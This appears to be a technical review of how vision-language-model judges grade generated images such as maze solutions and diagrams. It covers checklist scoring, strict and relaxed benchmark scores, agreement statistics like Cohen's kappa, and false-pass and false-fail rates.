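*Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025) contains one of the closest tests to this setup, although its judge is given no reference image. The judge is given a generated image, the prompt and one yes/no checklist question at a time. The paper compares people's answers with those of several judges, including versions of Qwen3-VL that reason before answering and versions that don't. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on questions people answered yes and its accuracy on those they answered no.

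| Size of Qwen3-VL | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 62.5% | 73.8% |
| 30 billion, of which 3 billion are active at a time | 69.6% | 77.4% |
| 32 billion | 69.5% | 77.5% |

For the smallest model, the average of the false-pass and false-fail rates on these questions fell from 37.5 percent to 26.2 percent with the thinking version. Guessing would give 50 percent. The thinking versions also had different training, so the reasoning may not account for the whole gain.

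*Multi-Crit* (2025) tested how well multimodal judges follow detailed criteria. It avoids that problem by using InternVL3.5, a VLM whose thinking can be switched on and off without changing the model. Thinking helped smaller judges most and larger ones little, and the researchers warn that it may even amplify the larger judges' biases. Judges also gained more on reasoning they could verify than on open-ended answers, which is encouraging for mazes, where a route is either right or wrong.

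Results for text judges are less favourable. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four language models score chatbot answers from 1 to 9, with and without writing a brief explanation first. They took either the most likely score, which a judge would normally write, or the average of all nine scores weighted by probability. The table shows how often two of the judges gave the better of two answers the higher score, counting ties as half.

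| | With explanation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most likely score | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o, average score | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, most likely score | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average score | 72.7% | 79.3% |

The explanation made little difference to GPT-4o and made Llama worse, especially when the researchers used the average. They attribute the harm to a narrower range of likely scores. Once the judge has written that an answer is excellent, it gives low scores almost no probability. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores fell from 0.103 without an explanation to 0.039 with one.

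The same thing could happen with a maze. Suppose a judge without reasoning gives a route a 0.6 probability of being right. With reasoning, it might write in 60 percent of runs that the routes match, and then answer yes with a probability of 0.99. In the other 40 percent, it might write that they differ and answer yes with a probability of 0.01. The average probability of yes over many runs is still about 0.6, but the judge looks almost certain in any single run. The probability after the reasoning would then be little better than the written verdict.

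Explanations didn't always hurt text judges. When Wang, Zhang and Choi asked the judges to choose directly between two answers, the smaller models relied heavily on explanations. Without an explanation, one model's accuracy on a set of chatbot conversations fell from 75.4 to 33.4 percent, even when the full probabilities were used. All four models are also old, and none had the kind of thinking stage that newer VLMs have.

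For a maze judge, the image results seem more relevant, since the judge has to check a fact, not rate quality. The literature seems to lack a direct experiment that gives one judge the same reference and candidate images with thinking on and off. Until someone runs one, letting the judge reason first is a sensible default for hard comparisons, though it probably matters less for checking which option is circled.

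The main drawback of reasoning first is the extra text that the judge has to write for every image. Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) avoided most of it in *Z-Reward*. They trained a 27-billion-parameter VLM to reason about a generated image and then give a probability for each possible score. They then trained a model a third of that size to produce the same probabilities without writing any reasoning. The large model agreed with human preferences 89.6 percent of the time, and the small one 88.6 percent. Preferences include taste, so the result may not carry over to mazes, where the judge has to follow a line turn by turn.

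### When the analysis and the verdict disagree

Putting the reasoning first doesn't guarantee that the verdict follows from it. Suppose a judge must check whether two maze solutions take the same route, and it writes: "Both routes start at the entrance. At the second junction the reference goes left, while the generated line goes right. Both reach the exit, and the generated path is clear and continuous. GRADE: C." The second sentence should have led to a no, but the next one lists things that are true of both images, and the judge seems to have graded the general impression. A program that reads only the grade records a false pass.

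It is unclear how often image judges give a verdict that contradicts their reasoning. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) does show that people and a language model can reliably identify such contradictions when VLMs answer questions. Three people judged whether the final answer was consistent with the reasoning before it in 600 examples, and they were unanimous on 92.3 percent. The language model, Qwen3-32B, agreed with the majority on 91.8 percent.

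A benchmark's designers could use the same method on saved analyses, but they shouldn't rely on the language model's count alone. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 verdicts contradict their analyses, and that the model misclassifies 8.2 percent of both the contradictory and the consistent verdicts. It would find about 28 of the contradictions but also flag about 80 consistent verdicts. A person would then have to read about 108 analyses instead of all 1,000.

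One way to prevent contradictions is to have the judge answer smaller questions first. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on about 48,000 generated and edited images to write criteria for the particular image, answer yes or no on each, summarise the answers, and then give a score. Because the judge still writes the score, the score could in principle contradict its answers. For a yes/no verdict, a program could do the last step and return no whenever a required check fails. In the maze example, the judge would first have to answer "Do both routes turn the same way at every junction?", and if it answered no, the program would return no.

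Reasoning first makes the verdict follow the analysis, but the analysis can still be wrong. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted one false statement about an image at the start of the reasoning of ten open VLMs, which could still see the image. For photographs of natural scenes, they used only questions that the models could answer unaided. The models answered correctly 94 percent of the time after a neutral sentence, but only 50 percent of the time after a false one. When the evidence was text instead of an image, the models answered correctly 86 percent of the time despite the false statement.

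These figures suggest that a judge that starts by wrongly writing "the generated line follows the reference route" may not look closely enough afterwards to correct the mistake. They don't measure how often a judge's own mistakes lead it to a wrong verdict, because these models were answering questions and the mistakes were planted. Recovery was better on charts and rendered mathematics than on natural scenes, and mazes may be closer to charts. Larger models only partly solved the problem.

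Describing each image separately might prevent some of these mistakes. The judge would describe the candidate's route in one request and the reference's route in another, then compare the descriptions in a third. The reference then couldn't influence the description of the candidate, and the judge would be comparing two texts, a setting in which Lyu and colleagues found that models recover from errors more easily. But if the judge misses a turn while describing the candidate, the comparison will repeat the mistake unless it also includes the images. Long routes and irregular shapes are also hard to put into words. Before anyone relies on this method, it should be tested against an ordinary side-by-side comparison, with false passes and false fails counted separately.

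## From yes/no answers to a benchmark score

The simplest benchmark score is the share of candidate images that get a yes. Chen and colleagues use it for their puzzles, with one verdict per image. This suits a maze because only the route needs checking. A drawing of a molecule must have the right atoms, bonds and labels, so a judge that gives one verdict must decide how serious a flaw warrants a no. If the judge answers a checklist of questions instead, the people who write the questions make most of those decisions in advance, and the answers show what the generator got wrong.

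A benchmark then needs a rule for combining the answers. *GenEval* (2023), an early example, uses an object detector to check each element of the prompt and gives the image a single pass or fail. On complex prompts, this agreed with human judgments better than CLIPScore did. Wang and colleagues calculate two scores from the checklist answers for each exam drawing, a single pass or fail and a score that gives partial credit.

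### Strict and relaxed scores

Each exam task has between 3 and 14 checklist questions, about seven on average, with weights that add up to 1. When instructing GPT-5 to draft the questions, Wang and colleagues asked for low weights on basic points and higher ones on details that need subject knowledge. They also ruled out questions like "Does the image show the correct structure of benzene?", which would reduce the checklist to one overall verdict.

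The judge gets all the questions in one request, along with the prompt and both images. It first describes everything in the candidate image. Then it reasons about each question, using the reference for comparison, and answers 1 or 0. It also grades the general qualities of spelling, readability and logical consistency (whether the labels match what the image shows) from 0 to 2, where a 2 allows tiny errors.

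Let $a_i$ be the answer to question $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The checklist result for one image is

$$C = \sum_i w_i a_i.$$

If $S$, $L$ and $R$ are the grades for spelling, logical consistency and readability, the two scores for the image are

$$\text{strict} = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if } C = 1 \text{ and } S = L = R = 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$\text{relaxed} = 100 \left( 0.7\,C + 0.1\,\tfrac{S}{2} + 0.1\,\tfrac{L}{2} + 0.1\,\tfrac{R}{2} \right).$$

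The benchmark scores are the averages over all images, so the strict score is the percentage of images that pass every check.

Suppose the task is to plot $y = e^x$. The questions below follow an example in the instructions to GPT-5, but the weights and answers are invented.

| Checklist question | Weight | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the graph of a function? | 0.1 | Yes |
| Does the curve go through (0, 1)? | 0.2 | No |
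| Does it approach the x-axis on the left? | 0.2 | Yes |
| Does it rise without limit on the right? | 0.2 | Yes |
| Is its slope always positive and increasing? | 0.3 | Yes |

The generator drew a curve that crosses the vertical axis at 2 and labelled that point (0, 1). The checklist result is 0.8. The judge gives 2 each for spelling and readability, but 1 for logical consistency because the label contradicts the axis. The relaxed score is 100 × (0.56 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.1), or 81, and the strict score is 0. The mistake lowers the relaxed score by 19 points because it counts in both the checklist and the consistency rating. A neat, correctly labelled sine curve would still get 37 relaxed points, 30 of them for spelling, logical consistency and readability.

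The two scores are useful for different generators.

| Generator | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 70.2 | 93.0 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 42.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 13.1 | 62.2 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 12.3 | 59.5 |
| FLUX.2 max | 8.6 | 61.6 |
| HiDream-I1-Full | 0.0 | 21.2 |

Ten of the generators had a strict score of zero, so only the relaxed score, which ranged from 6.7 to 21.2, distinguished them. The strict score separates the top generators better. The two scores can also rank generators differently. Seedream 4.5 is ahead of FLUX.2 max on the strict score but behind it on the relaxed one. Strict results have since improved, and *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) cites 74.6 percent for GPT-Image-2.

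### What the human study supports

To test the judge, Wang and colleagues had five experts grade 250 images generated by GPT-Image-1. The experts gave each image an overall rating from 1 to 10, then assessed it on the same checklist and general qualities as the judge. The relaxed score correlated with their overall ratings at 0.84, compared with 0.81 for the checklist result alone, 0.18 for VQAScore and 0.16 for CLIPScore.

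This is good evidence for the relaxed score, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the checklist. VQAScore had no reference image and had to cover a prompt of about 75 words with one question. A closer comparison would give GPT-5 the same images and ask for one overall verdict. Wang and colleagues also chose the weights of 0.7 and 0.1 to fit human preferences, so the 0.84 may be slightly too high if they calculated it on the same images they used to choose the weights.

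The study provides less evidence about the strict score. If GPT-Image-1 did as well on these images as on the whole benchmark, only about 33 of the 250 passed every check. The published correlations don't show whether the experts would have passed the same ones.

The experts' checklist answers also served to compare judges.

| Judge | Same answer as experts | Correlation of relaxed score with experts' ratings |
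|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 84.2% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 88.5% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 86.7% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 87.6% | 0.83 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 86.4% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters, thinking | 75.1% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5% | 0.56 |
| Intern-S1-mini, 8 billion parameters, thinking | 56.6% | 0.02 |

A little reasoning helped GPT-5, but more did not, and high effort raised the cost per image from 2.4 to 6.5 cents. The differences between the low, medium and high settings are small enough to be chance, but the gap between GPT-5 and the weakest judges is too large for that. Even with the reference image and a detailed checklist, Intern-S1-mini was hardly more useful than guessing, which would get about half the answers right.

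### How errors compound

Even the best judge in this comparison disagreed with the experts on about one question in nine. A wrong answer changes the relaxed score only by the weight of its question, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Under the strict score, a single incorrect "no" fails the whole image.

Consider a checklist of seven questions and a judge that answers each one correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors. Leave the three general qualities aside. A perfect image passes only if the judge gets all seven answers right:

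$$0.95^7 \approx 0.70.$$

An image with one flaw passes if the judge misses the flaw and answers the other six questions correctly:

$$0.05 \times 0.95^6 \approx 0.037.$$

The judge is equally accurate on satisfied and unsatisfied requirements, but it fails 30 percent of perfect images and passes fewer than 4 percent of images with one flaw. If a generator produces 50 perfect images and 50 with one flaw, about 37 pass, so the strict score is 37 instead of 50. The average checklist result, with all requirements weighted equally, would fall much less, from 0.93 to 0.89.

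Longer checklists make this worse. The same judge would pass 86 percent of perfect images with three questions and 49 percent with fourteen. Exam tasks with more questions may therefore look harder than they are.

The direction of the judge's errors also matters. A judge that never rejects a correct detail but overlooks 20 percent of flaws would pass all 50 perfect images and 10 of the others, for a score of 60. Designers can correct for these errors if they know both error rates, but not if they have only a single accuracy figure.

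Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the 95 percent judge makes all its mistakes on the same images, for example because it misreads 5 percent of images and gets every answer about them wrong, 95 percent of perfect images pass. If no two mistakes fall on the same image, only 65 percent pass, so the figure of 70 percent for independent errors is close to the worst case.

Shared errors let more badly flawed images pass than independent errors do. With independent errors, an image with three flaws would pass about once in 10,000 attempts. But if the judge mistakenly grades the reference instead of the generated image in 5 percent of cases, such an image passes 5 percent of the time, however many flaws it has. Wang and colleagues' judge writes one description of the image before answering every question, so an error in that description could affect several answers. Asking each question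 in a separate request would probably make the errors more independent. That would reduce false passes on very bad images, but it could also produce more false fails on perfect ones.

The exam results suggest that the judge's errors are not independent. If they were, and the judge were 88.5 percent accurate on every question, a perfect image with seven questions would pass about 43 percent of the time, and no generator could score much higher. Nano Banana Pro scored 70.2, even though its images also had to satisfy three more grades. The judge's errors may cluster, or it may be more accurate on good images. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In a further test on 500 images from five generators, the judge's checklist results differed from people's by an average of 0.068 for Nano Banana Pro and 0.134 for Qwen-Image-2512, one of the weaker generators.

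Agreement on individual questions is therefore a poor guide to how well a strict score works. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), a test of generators that combine several reference images, Gemini-3-Pro's answers matched people's on 85.3 percent of 5,924 checklist items, spread over 800 images at about 7.4 per image. If the disagreements were independent, every answer would match for only 31 percent of images. The real share could be much higher, but finding it requires counting the images for which every answer matches. Anyone who publishes a strict score should report that count too.

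### Gates and averages

Hu, Bell and Zheng's benchmark has 801 prompts that are very hard for recent generators, such as a picture of 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. The judge first answers easy checklist questions, for example whether there are many dice and whether their top faces are clearly visible. If any answer is no, the grading stops and the image scores zero. Otherwise, the program goes on to the hard questions, here the number of dice and the sum of their top faces. For most hard questions, the program marks the evidence on the image, and it leaves a task out of the score if this marking fails.

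The hard questions, which average 2.2 per task, then produce a strict and a relaxed score. Nano Banana Pro got 23.9 on the strict score and 40.0 on the relaxed one. The easy-question gate doesn't change whether an image passes every check, because failing an easy question already rules that out. It does change the relaxed score, by withholding partial credit from images that fail an easy question, and it avoids running the hard checks on those images.

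However, an image gets zero if the judge wrongly answers no to even one gate question. Suppose the gate has two easy questions, and the judge makes this mistake on each of them 5 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, almost 10 percent of perfect images get zero, which lowers the average score of perfect images by nearly ten points out of 100. If the same two questions had ordinary weights of 0.05 each, the errors would lower that average by only half a point. A gate should therefore contain only questions that the judge almost never gets wrong. On 131 easy questions, Hu, Bell and Zheng found 94.7 percent agreement with people. Asking three times and taking the majority answer raised this to only 95.3 percent.

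Han and colleagues take the opposite approach and let success on one check make up for failure on another. They score each final image as the average of its four yes/no checks, so solving the task counts for only a quarter of the score.

| Generator | Scene preserved | Rules followed | Clean picture | Task solved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1, mazes only | 96.0 | 23.0 | 98.0 | 5.0 | 55.5 |
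| Seedream 4.0, all tasks | 50.6 | 28.7 | 66.6 | 19.9 | 41.5 |
| FLUX.1-Kontext-dev, all tasks | 65.1 | 13.1 | 75.9 | 1.6 | 38.9 |
| Kling 1.6, all tasks | 59.5 | 6.3 | 52.5 | 1.6 | 30.0 |
| Sora 2 Pro, all tasks | 24.5 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 17.8 |

GPT-Image-1 averages 55.5 on mazes, though it solves only one in twenty. Nearly all its points come from keeping the maze intact and drawing cleanly. A program that returned the empty maze unchanged should pass both checks and get 50 points. It would get 75 if the judge also marked a maze with no line as breaking no rules.

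The average can rank a model above one that solves more tasks. For the video generators Kling 1.6 and Sora 2 Pro, the judge grades the last frame. Kling's average is 12 points higher, but Sora solves about six times as many tasks. FLUX.1-Kontext-dev's average comes within three points of Seedream 4.0's, but it solves less than a tenth as many tasks.

The four separate figures are still useful because they show, for instance, that GPT-Image-1 fails on the route and not on the drawing. But their average would mislead anyone who read it as the share of tasks solved. A strict score over the same four checks could not exceed 5 for GPT-Image-1's mazes, because an image that fails the task fails overall.

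### Yes/no answers or a scale

A scale can preserve differences that a single yes or no loses. In *Thinking in Pictures*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) test image generators on 2,000 visual reasoning tasks. Some tasks have one correct answer, such as the missing cell of a pattern. Others, such as continuing a scene or matching a style, allow many good answers, and an image may partly succeed. The judge, Gemini-3.1-Flash, compares each candidate with a reference image and scores it from 0 to 5 on each of three criteria: visual quality, structure and correct reasoning. The researchers average the results of three such judgments. Reasoning counts for 65 percent of the total, so an image that scores zero for reasoning can still receive up to 35 points out of 100.

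On 500 tasks, this judge's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with those of human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.634. The yes/no checklist in *MDMR-Bench* reached 0.642. The two studies used different images and tasks, so the similar results show only that both methods can work reasonably well.

Coarse scales also create ties. In *LH-Bench* (2026), a VLM graded work by AI agents, and researchers compared the winners under its grades with those chosen by human experts. On a 3-point scale, the VLM tied 27 percent of the comparisons, while the experts tied 13 percent. A 5-point scale removed this mismatch in tie rates, but agreement with the experts (kappa) rose only from 0.073 to 0.082, still close to chance. A single yes/no verdict would probably produce even more ties, since any two images that pass would tie.

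The main argument for yes/no answers is that judges seem better at detecting whether something is present than at measuring how much of it there is. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), which examines the values that generated images express, kappa with human reviewers was 0.65 when the task was to record whether a value was present. When three VLMs compared how strongly two images expressed a value, the best reached 0.30. People rated the two images about the same in 30 of 60 pairs, while the VLM majority did so in only 5. Human annotators also agreed with one another at only 0.30 on this comparison, so the question itself explains part of the low agreement.

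A judge can also identify errors correctly but give inaccurate scores. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), GPT-4o graded written answers about scientific figures. It was fairly reliable at identifying the visual errors in an answer, but its scores averaged 15 points lower than people's on a 100-point scale. Because it scored all the models lower, their ranking stayed the same. Such an offset would matter more for a benchmark that reports the percentage of correct images.

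The most direct comparison of scales comes from language models judging text. Across six benchmarks, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the models agreed with people most on a scale of 0 to 5 and least on a scale of 0 to 10. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied the randomness of the models' replies. This supports short scales over long ones, but doesn't show whether 0 to 5 is better than yes or no.

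Han and colleagues' judge scored intermediate steps from 0 to 100 and final images as yes or no, which allows a rough comparison of stability. With both converted to a range from 0 to 1, the judge's variance across three runs was 0.034 on the 0 to 100 scale and 0.029 on yes/no. For the three human experts, the variance was 0.051 on the 0 to 100 scale and 0.011 on yes/no. The experts were much more consistent on yes/no questions, but the judge was only slightly more consistent. The two scales were applied to different images, so the type of answer may not explain either gap.

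A checklist turns yes/no answers into a scale, which avoids much of the choice between the two. Seven equally weighted questions give eight possible results, and each step up means the image meets one more requirement. Repeated yes/no judgments can also produce a graded score. In one of the caption tests that Lin and colleagues used, at least three people judged each image and caption, and the human score is the share who said yes.

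Scales can show uncertainty too. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) uses the probabilities that a judge assigns to the possible ratings, and treats a wide spread as a sign of doubt. The probability of "yes" gives similar information for a single question. Yes/no questions therefore lose little for mazes, molecules and other tasks with definite requirements, as long as there are enough questions. A short scale makes more sense for tasks like matching a style, which is hard to divide into separate facts.

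## How often the verdict is wrong, and in which direction

The error rates that researchers find by comparing a judge with people depend partly on what the people see and which images they get.

### Checking a judge against people

Chen and colleagues had annotators with PhD-level training compare each of the 280 images that Nano Banana Pro produced for their puzzles with its reference image, as the judge had done. For *MDMR-Bench*, five people answered each checklist question while looking at the instruction, the reference images and the candidate image. It hid the generators' names, shuffled the images and used the majority answer. Hiding the names stops people from favouring a generator with a good reputation. Graders also shouldn't see the judge's verdict, because they may follow it when they are unsure.

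People also make labeling mistakes, and these matter most when the judge is good. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, had three people label generated images. Two of them agreed on 98 of 100 images, and the third agreed with one of the others on 93 of another 100. In Chen and colleagues' study, the judge and the annotators disagreed on only 11 of the 280 images. If the annotators mislabeled 2 percent of the images, those five or six mistakes would equal about half of the judge's apparent errors.

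The simplest way to choose images is to grade every image from one generator, as Chen and colleagues did. This gives unbiased error rates for that generator, but not necessarily for others. A random sample from several generators gives average rates, which may not match the rates for any one of them.

*Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a way to find some false passes without human graders. The researchers scored images against prompts written for other images, so they could count every pass as a mistake. They used four mismatched images for each of 800 prompts in one test and 527 in another. The equivalent for mazes would be to pair one maze's reference image with an attempt at a different maze. This would catch only crude errors. A judge that never confuses two mazes can still miss a wrong turning, so its false-pass rate on real attempts is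 probably higher than this test would show.

### Agreement, chance and error rates

These are the results for Chen and colleagues' puzzle judge, Gemini-3-Flash.

| | Humans: right | Humans: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 67 | 3 | 70 |
| Judge: no | 8 | 202 | 210 |
| Total | 75 | 205 | 280 |

The judge's verdict matched people's on 269 of the 280 images, or 96.1 percent. But most of the images were wrong, so answering no every time would have given 73.2 percent agreement.

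Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of images on which the judge and people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Luck here means that the judge gives the same number of yes answers as before, but to random images. The puzzle judge said yes to 25 percent of the images and people accepted 26.8 percent, so

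$$p_e = 0.25 \times 0.268 + 0.75 \times 0.732 \approx 0.616,$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.961 - 0.616}{1 - 0.616} \approx 0.90.$$

A judge that always answers no gets a kappa of 0. The puzzle judge's kappa of 0.90 is very high, so its agreement with people wasn't just a result of most images being wrong.

Other judges look much worse after the correction. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested image generators on prompts that forbid something, such as "a non-red cup". Three people labeled each of 600 images, and the paper compared several judges with the majority label. Its published figures imply that people accepted 206 of the images, while mPLUG, a small older model for answering questions about images, accepted only 53. mPLUG agreed with people on 69 percent of the images, but its kappa was 0.16.

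Two judges can also rank differently by kappa than by raw agreement. On the checklist questions in *MDMR-Bench*, GPT-5.4 agreed with people slightly more often than Gemini-3-Pro (85.4 against 85.3 percent) but had a lower kappa (0.618 against 0.642). Both differences are small, so it would be unwise to choose between these judges on either measure alone.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges of text and found a large gap between agreement and kappa for all of them. On MT-Bench, where judges choose the better of two chatbot answers, agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher. The best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Part of the gap may come from ties, which the agreement figures exclude. For a yes/no judge on an equal mix of right and wrong images, 85 percent agreement would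 give a kappa of about 0.70.

The kappa between human annotators is a useful comparison for a judge's kappa, but a judge can exceed it. Elfatairy and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority of the other two and got a kappa of 0.66. The best judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, reached 0.74 against the majority of all three. This doesn't mean the judge was better than people, because a majority of three contains less noise than a majority of two.

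Kappa also has a drawback, because it depends on the quality of the generator as well as the judge's error rates. If the puzzle judge kept the same error rates but graded a generator that gets only 2 percent of puzzles right, agreement would rise to 98.4 percent, while kappa would fall to 0.68.

The false-pass and false-fail rates avoid this problem and show the direction of the errors. The puzzle judge had a false-pass rate of 3 / 205, or 1.5 percent, and a false-fail rate of 8 / 75, or 10.7 percent, so it was strict. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 0.5 to 4 percent for false passes and 5 to 20 percent for false fails. They don't overlap, so the strictness is unlikely to be due to chance, although its size is uncertain.

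This strictness had little effect on the generator's score, which was 25.0 percent from the judge and 26.8 percent from people, because the three false passes partly offset the eight false fails. The average also combines easy and hard puzzles. The judge passed none of the mazes, so if people rejected them all too, the study provides no evidence about whether the judge would recognise a correct one.

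### The same model on a different test

Santelmo and colleagues also used Gemini-3-Flash, but gave it written criteria instead of a reference image. They checked it on 66 images and found 90.9 percent agreement with people.

| | Humans: right | Humans: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 29 | 4 | 33 |
| Judge: no | 2 | 31 | 33 |
| Total | 31 | 35 | 66 |

On this test, the false-pass rate was 11.4 percent (4 of 35) and the false-fail rate was 6.5 percent (2 of 31), so the judge looks lenient. The same model did better on 88 text answers, with 96.6 percent agreement, two false passes and one false fail.

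For the image results, the researchers aimed to sample roughly equal numbers of answers that the judge had graded correct and incorrect, so that neither group would dominate the agreement figure. This works well for estimating how often each verdict is right, which was 29 of 33 times for yes and 31 of 33 times for no. But it distorts the false-pass and false-fail rates unless the judge also passes half of the images outside the sample.

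If the judge passes only a quarter of all images, the sample over-represents its yes verdicts and its false passes, and under-represents its false fails. The table below keeps the reliability of each verdict the same and changes only the share of images the judge passes.

| Share of all images that pass | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.1% | 17.1% |
| 42% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
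| 50% | 11.4% | 6.5% |
| 75% | 27.9% | 2.2% |

At 25 percent, the apparently lenient judge is strict. In the full benchmark, the judge passed 54.8 percent of images from the best generator and 51.2 percent from the next best, but fewer from weaker ones. The real rates could therefore be close to equal. The sample also contained only six errors, too few to show whether the judge is lenient or strict even if the sampling had been random.

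The two studies used different tasks, generators, human graders and output formats, and only Chen and colleagues told their judge to fail unclear answers. Their results therefore don't show that a reference image makes a judge strict. To isolate the effect of the reference, researchers would have to give one judge the same candidate images twice, once with references and once with written criteria, and keep the rest of the prompt unchanged.

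### How common leniency is

Studies of text judges have found leniency more often than strictness. *Judging the Judges* (2024) estimated it with a simple model, in which a judge gives the correct verdict with probability $P_c$ and otherwise guesses, saying "correct" with probability $P_+$. This gives

$$\text{false-pass rate} = (1 - P_c)\,P_+,$$

$$\text{false-fail rate} = (1 - P_c)(1 - P_+).$$

For GPT-4, $P_c$ was 0.87 and $P_+$ was 0.69, which implies about 9 percent false passes and 4 percent false fails. Llama2-70B almost always guessed "correct", so the same calculation gives about 34 percent false passes and less than 1 percent false fails. Leniency was common among these judges, but JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained for judging, guessed "correct" only 19 percent of the time.

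Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found a more extreme case. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school pupils, then had all 14 judge whether the feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback, a false-pass rate above 75 percent.

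The agreement rate did not show this because only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted everything would have agreed with the experts more than 92 percent of the time. The same could happen with image judges as generators improve and most candidate images become correct. But judging feedback on code is more open-ended than judging a maze, and a judge without a reference answer has to find the mistake on its own.

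Results for image judges are more mixed. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that a VLM matched human ratings well on how relevant an image was to the prompt, but was too generous about visual defects such as unreadable text, misaligned layouts and glitches at the edges of objects. These ratings are on a scale, so they don't give a false-pass rate, but they suggest that VLMs may be more lenient about small flaws than about missing content, which is a concern for mazes and diagrams.

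The table below gives error rates from studies with yes/no verdicts. For the prompts with negations, the figures are calculated from the precision, recall and kappa that Elfatairy and colleagues published.

| Judge | Images | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Puzzles, with a reference image | 1.5% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Prompts with negations | 8.1% | 18.0% |
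| Qwen3-VL-8B | Prompts with negations | 9.1% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Objects, colours, counts and positions | 18.8% | 5.0% |

Qwen3-VL-8B was a strict judge in one result and a lenient one in another, which comes from Bhatnagar, whose judge also answered several questions about each image. A model's leniency is therefore not fixed, and developers can't assume that error rates measured on one benchmark apply to another.

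The verdicts on negations may have been strict partly because Elfatairy and colleagues asked an average of 4.66 questions about each image and passed it only if every answer was correct. Like a strict score, this rule makes false fails more common and false passes rarer, so a judge can be lenient on individual questions and still be strict on whole images.

### Making a judge stricter

A natural response to leniency is to tell the judge to be strict. No published experiment seems to have given an image judge the same images with and without such an instruction and counted both kinds of error. The instruction might make the judge compare the images more carefully, or it might just make it answer "no" more often, which would reduce false passes and increase false fails without making the judge better at telling right images from wrong ones.

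Youden's index, usually written as $J$, helps to separate these possibilities:

$$J = 1 - \text{false-pass rate} - \text{false-fail rate}.$$

Youden's $J$ is 1 minus the false-pass rate minus the false-fail rate. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, however often it says yes. If a strict prompt lowers false passes from 20 to 10 percent and raises false fails from 5 to 15 percent, $J$ stays at 0.75. The prompt has changed the balance between the errors without improving accuracy as measured by $J$, though this may still be useful if false passes do more harm than false fails.

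Among the text judges in Jain and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback (53.5 percent) but accepted the least valid feedback (83.8 percent). Its $J$ was 0.37, compared with about 0.21 for a judge that accepts 96 percent of valid feedback and rejects 25 percent of invalid feedback. With 7.5 percent of the feedback invalid, the strict judge would agree with people about 82 percent of the time and the lenient one about 91 percent. Choosing by agreement would therefore favor the lenient judge, even though it is worse at telling valid from invalid feedback.

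Combining several judges is another way to be stricter. Jain and colleagues marked feedback as invalid if at least 4 of 14 judges rejected it. This rule caught 30.9 percent of invalid feedback, up from 19.2 percent under majority voting, and still accepted 95.5 percent of valid feedback. The largest error in a model's overall score fell from 4.8 to 2.8 percentage points. But they needed human labels to choose the threshold, and most invalid feedback still passed.

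Bhatnagar accepted an image only if both a VLM and an object detector passed it. The figures below are for images that another VLM had selected as the best of 16 attempts.

| | VLM judge alone | Both judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong images passed | 34.7% | 11.0% |
| Right images passed | 95.0% | 77.9% |
| $J$ | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The second judge removed about two-thirds of the false passes, but false fails rose from 5.0 to 22.1 percent. $J$ improved slightly, so the detector made the verdicts somewhat better at separating correct images from incorrect ones, as well as stricter. For a maze, the second judge could be a program that checks whether the line crosses a wall.

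The wording of the instructions can also affect accuracy. Every VLM that Elfatairy and colleagues tested did worse when asked whether a bench was "non-wooden" than when asked whether it was wooden, with kappa falling by 0.01 to 0.19. A strict prompt full of negative conditions could therefore make a judge less accurate, and whoever writes one should test it on images that people have graded.

### When a generator exploits the judge

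A small false-pass rate can become a serious problem when a program makes many attempts and keeps the one that the judge likes best. Suppose a generator can't solve a particular maze, and the judge passes each wrong attempt with a probability of 1.5 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts passes is

$$1 - 0.985^{16} \approx 0.21.$$

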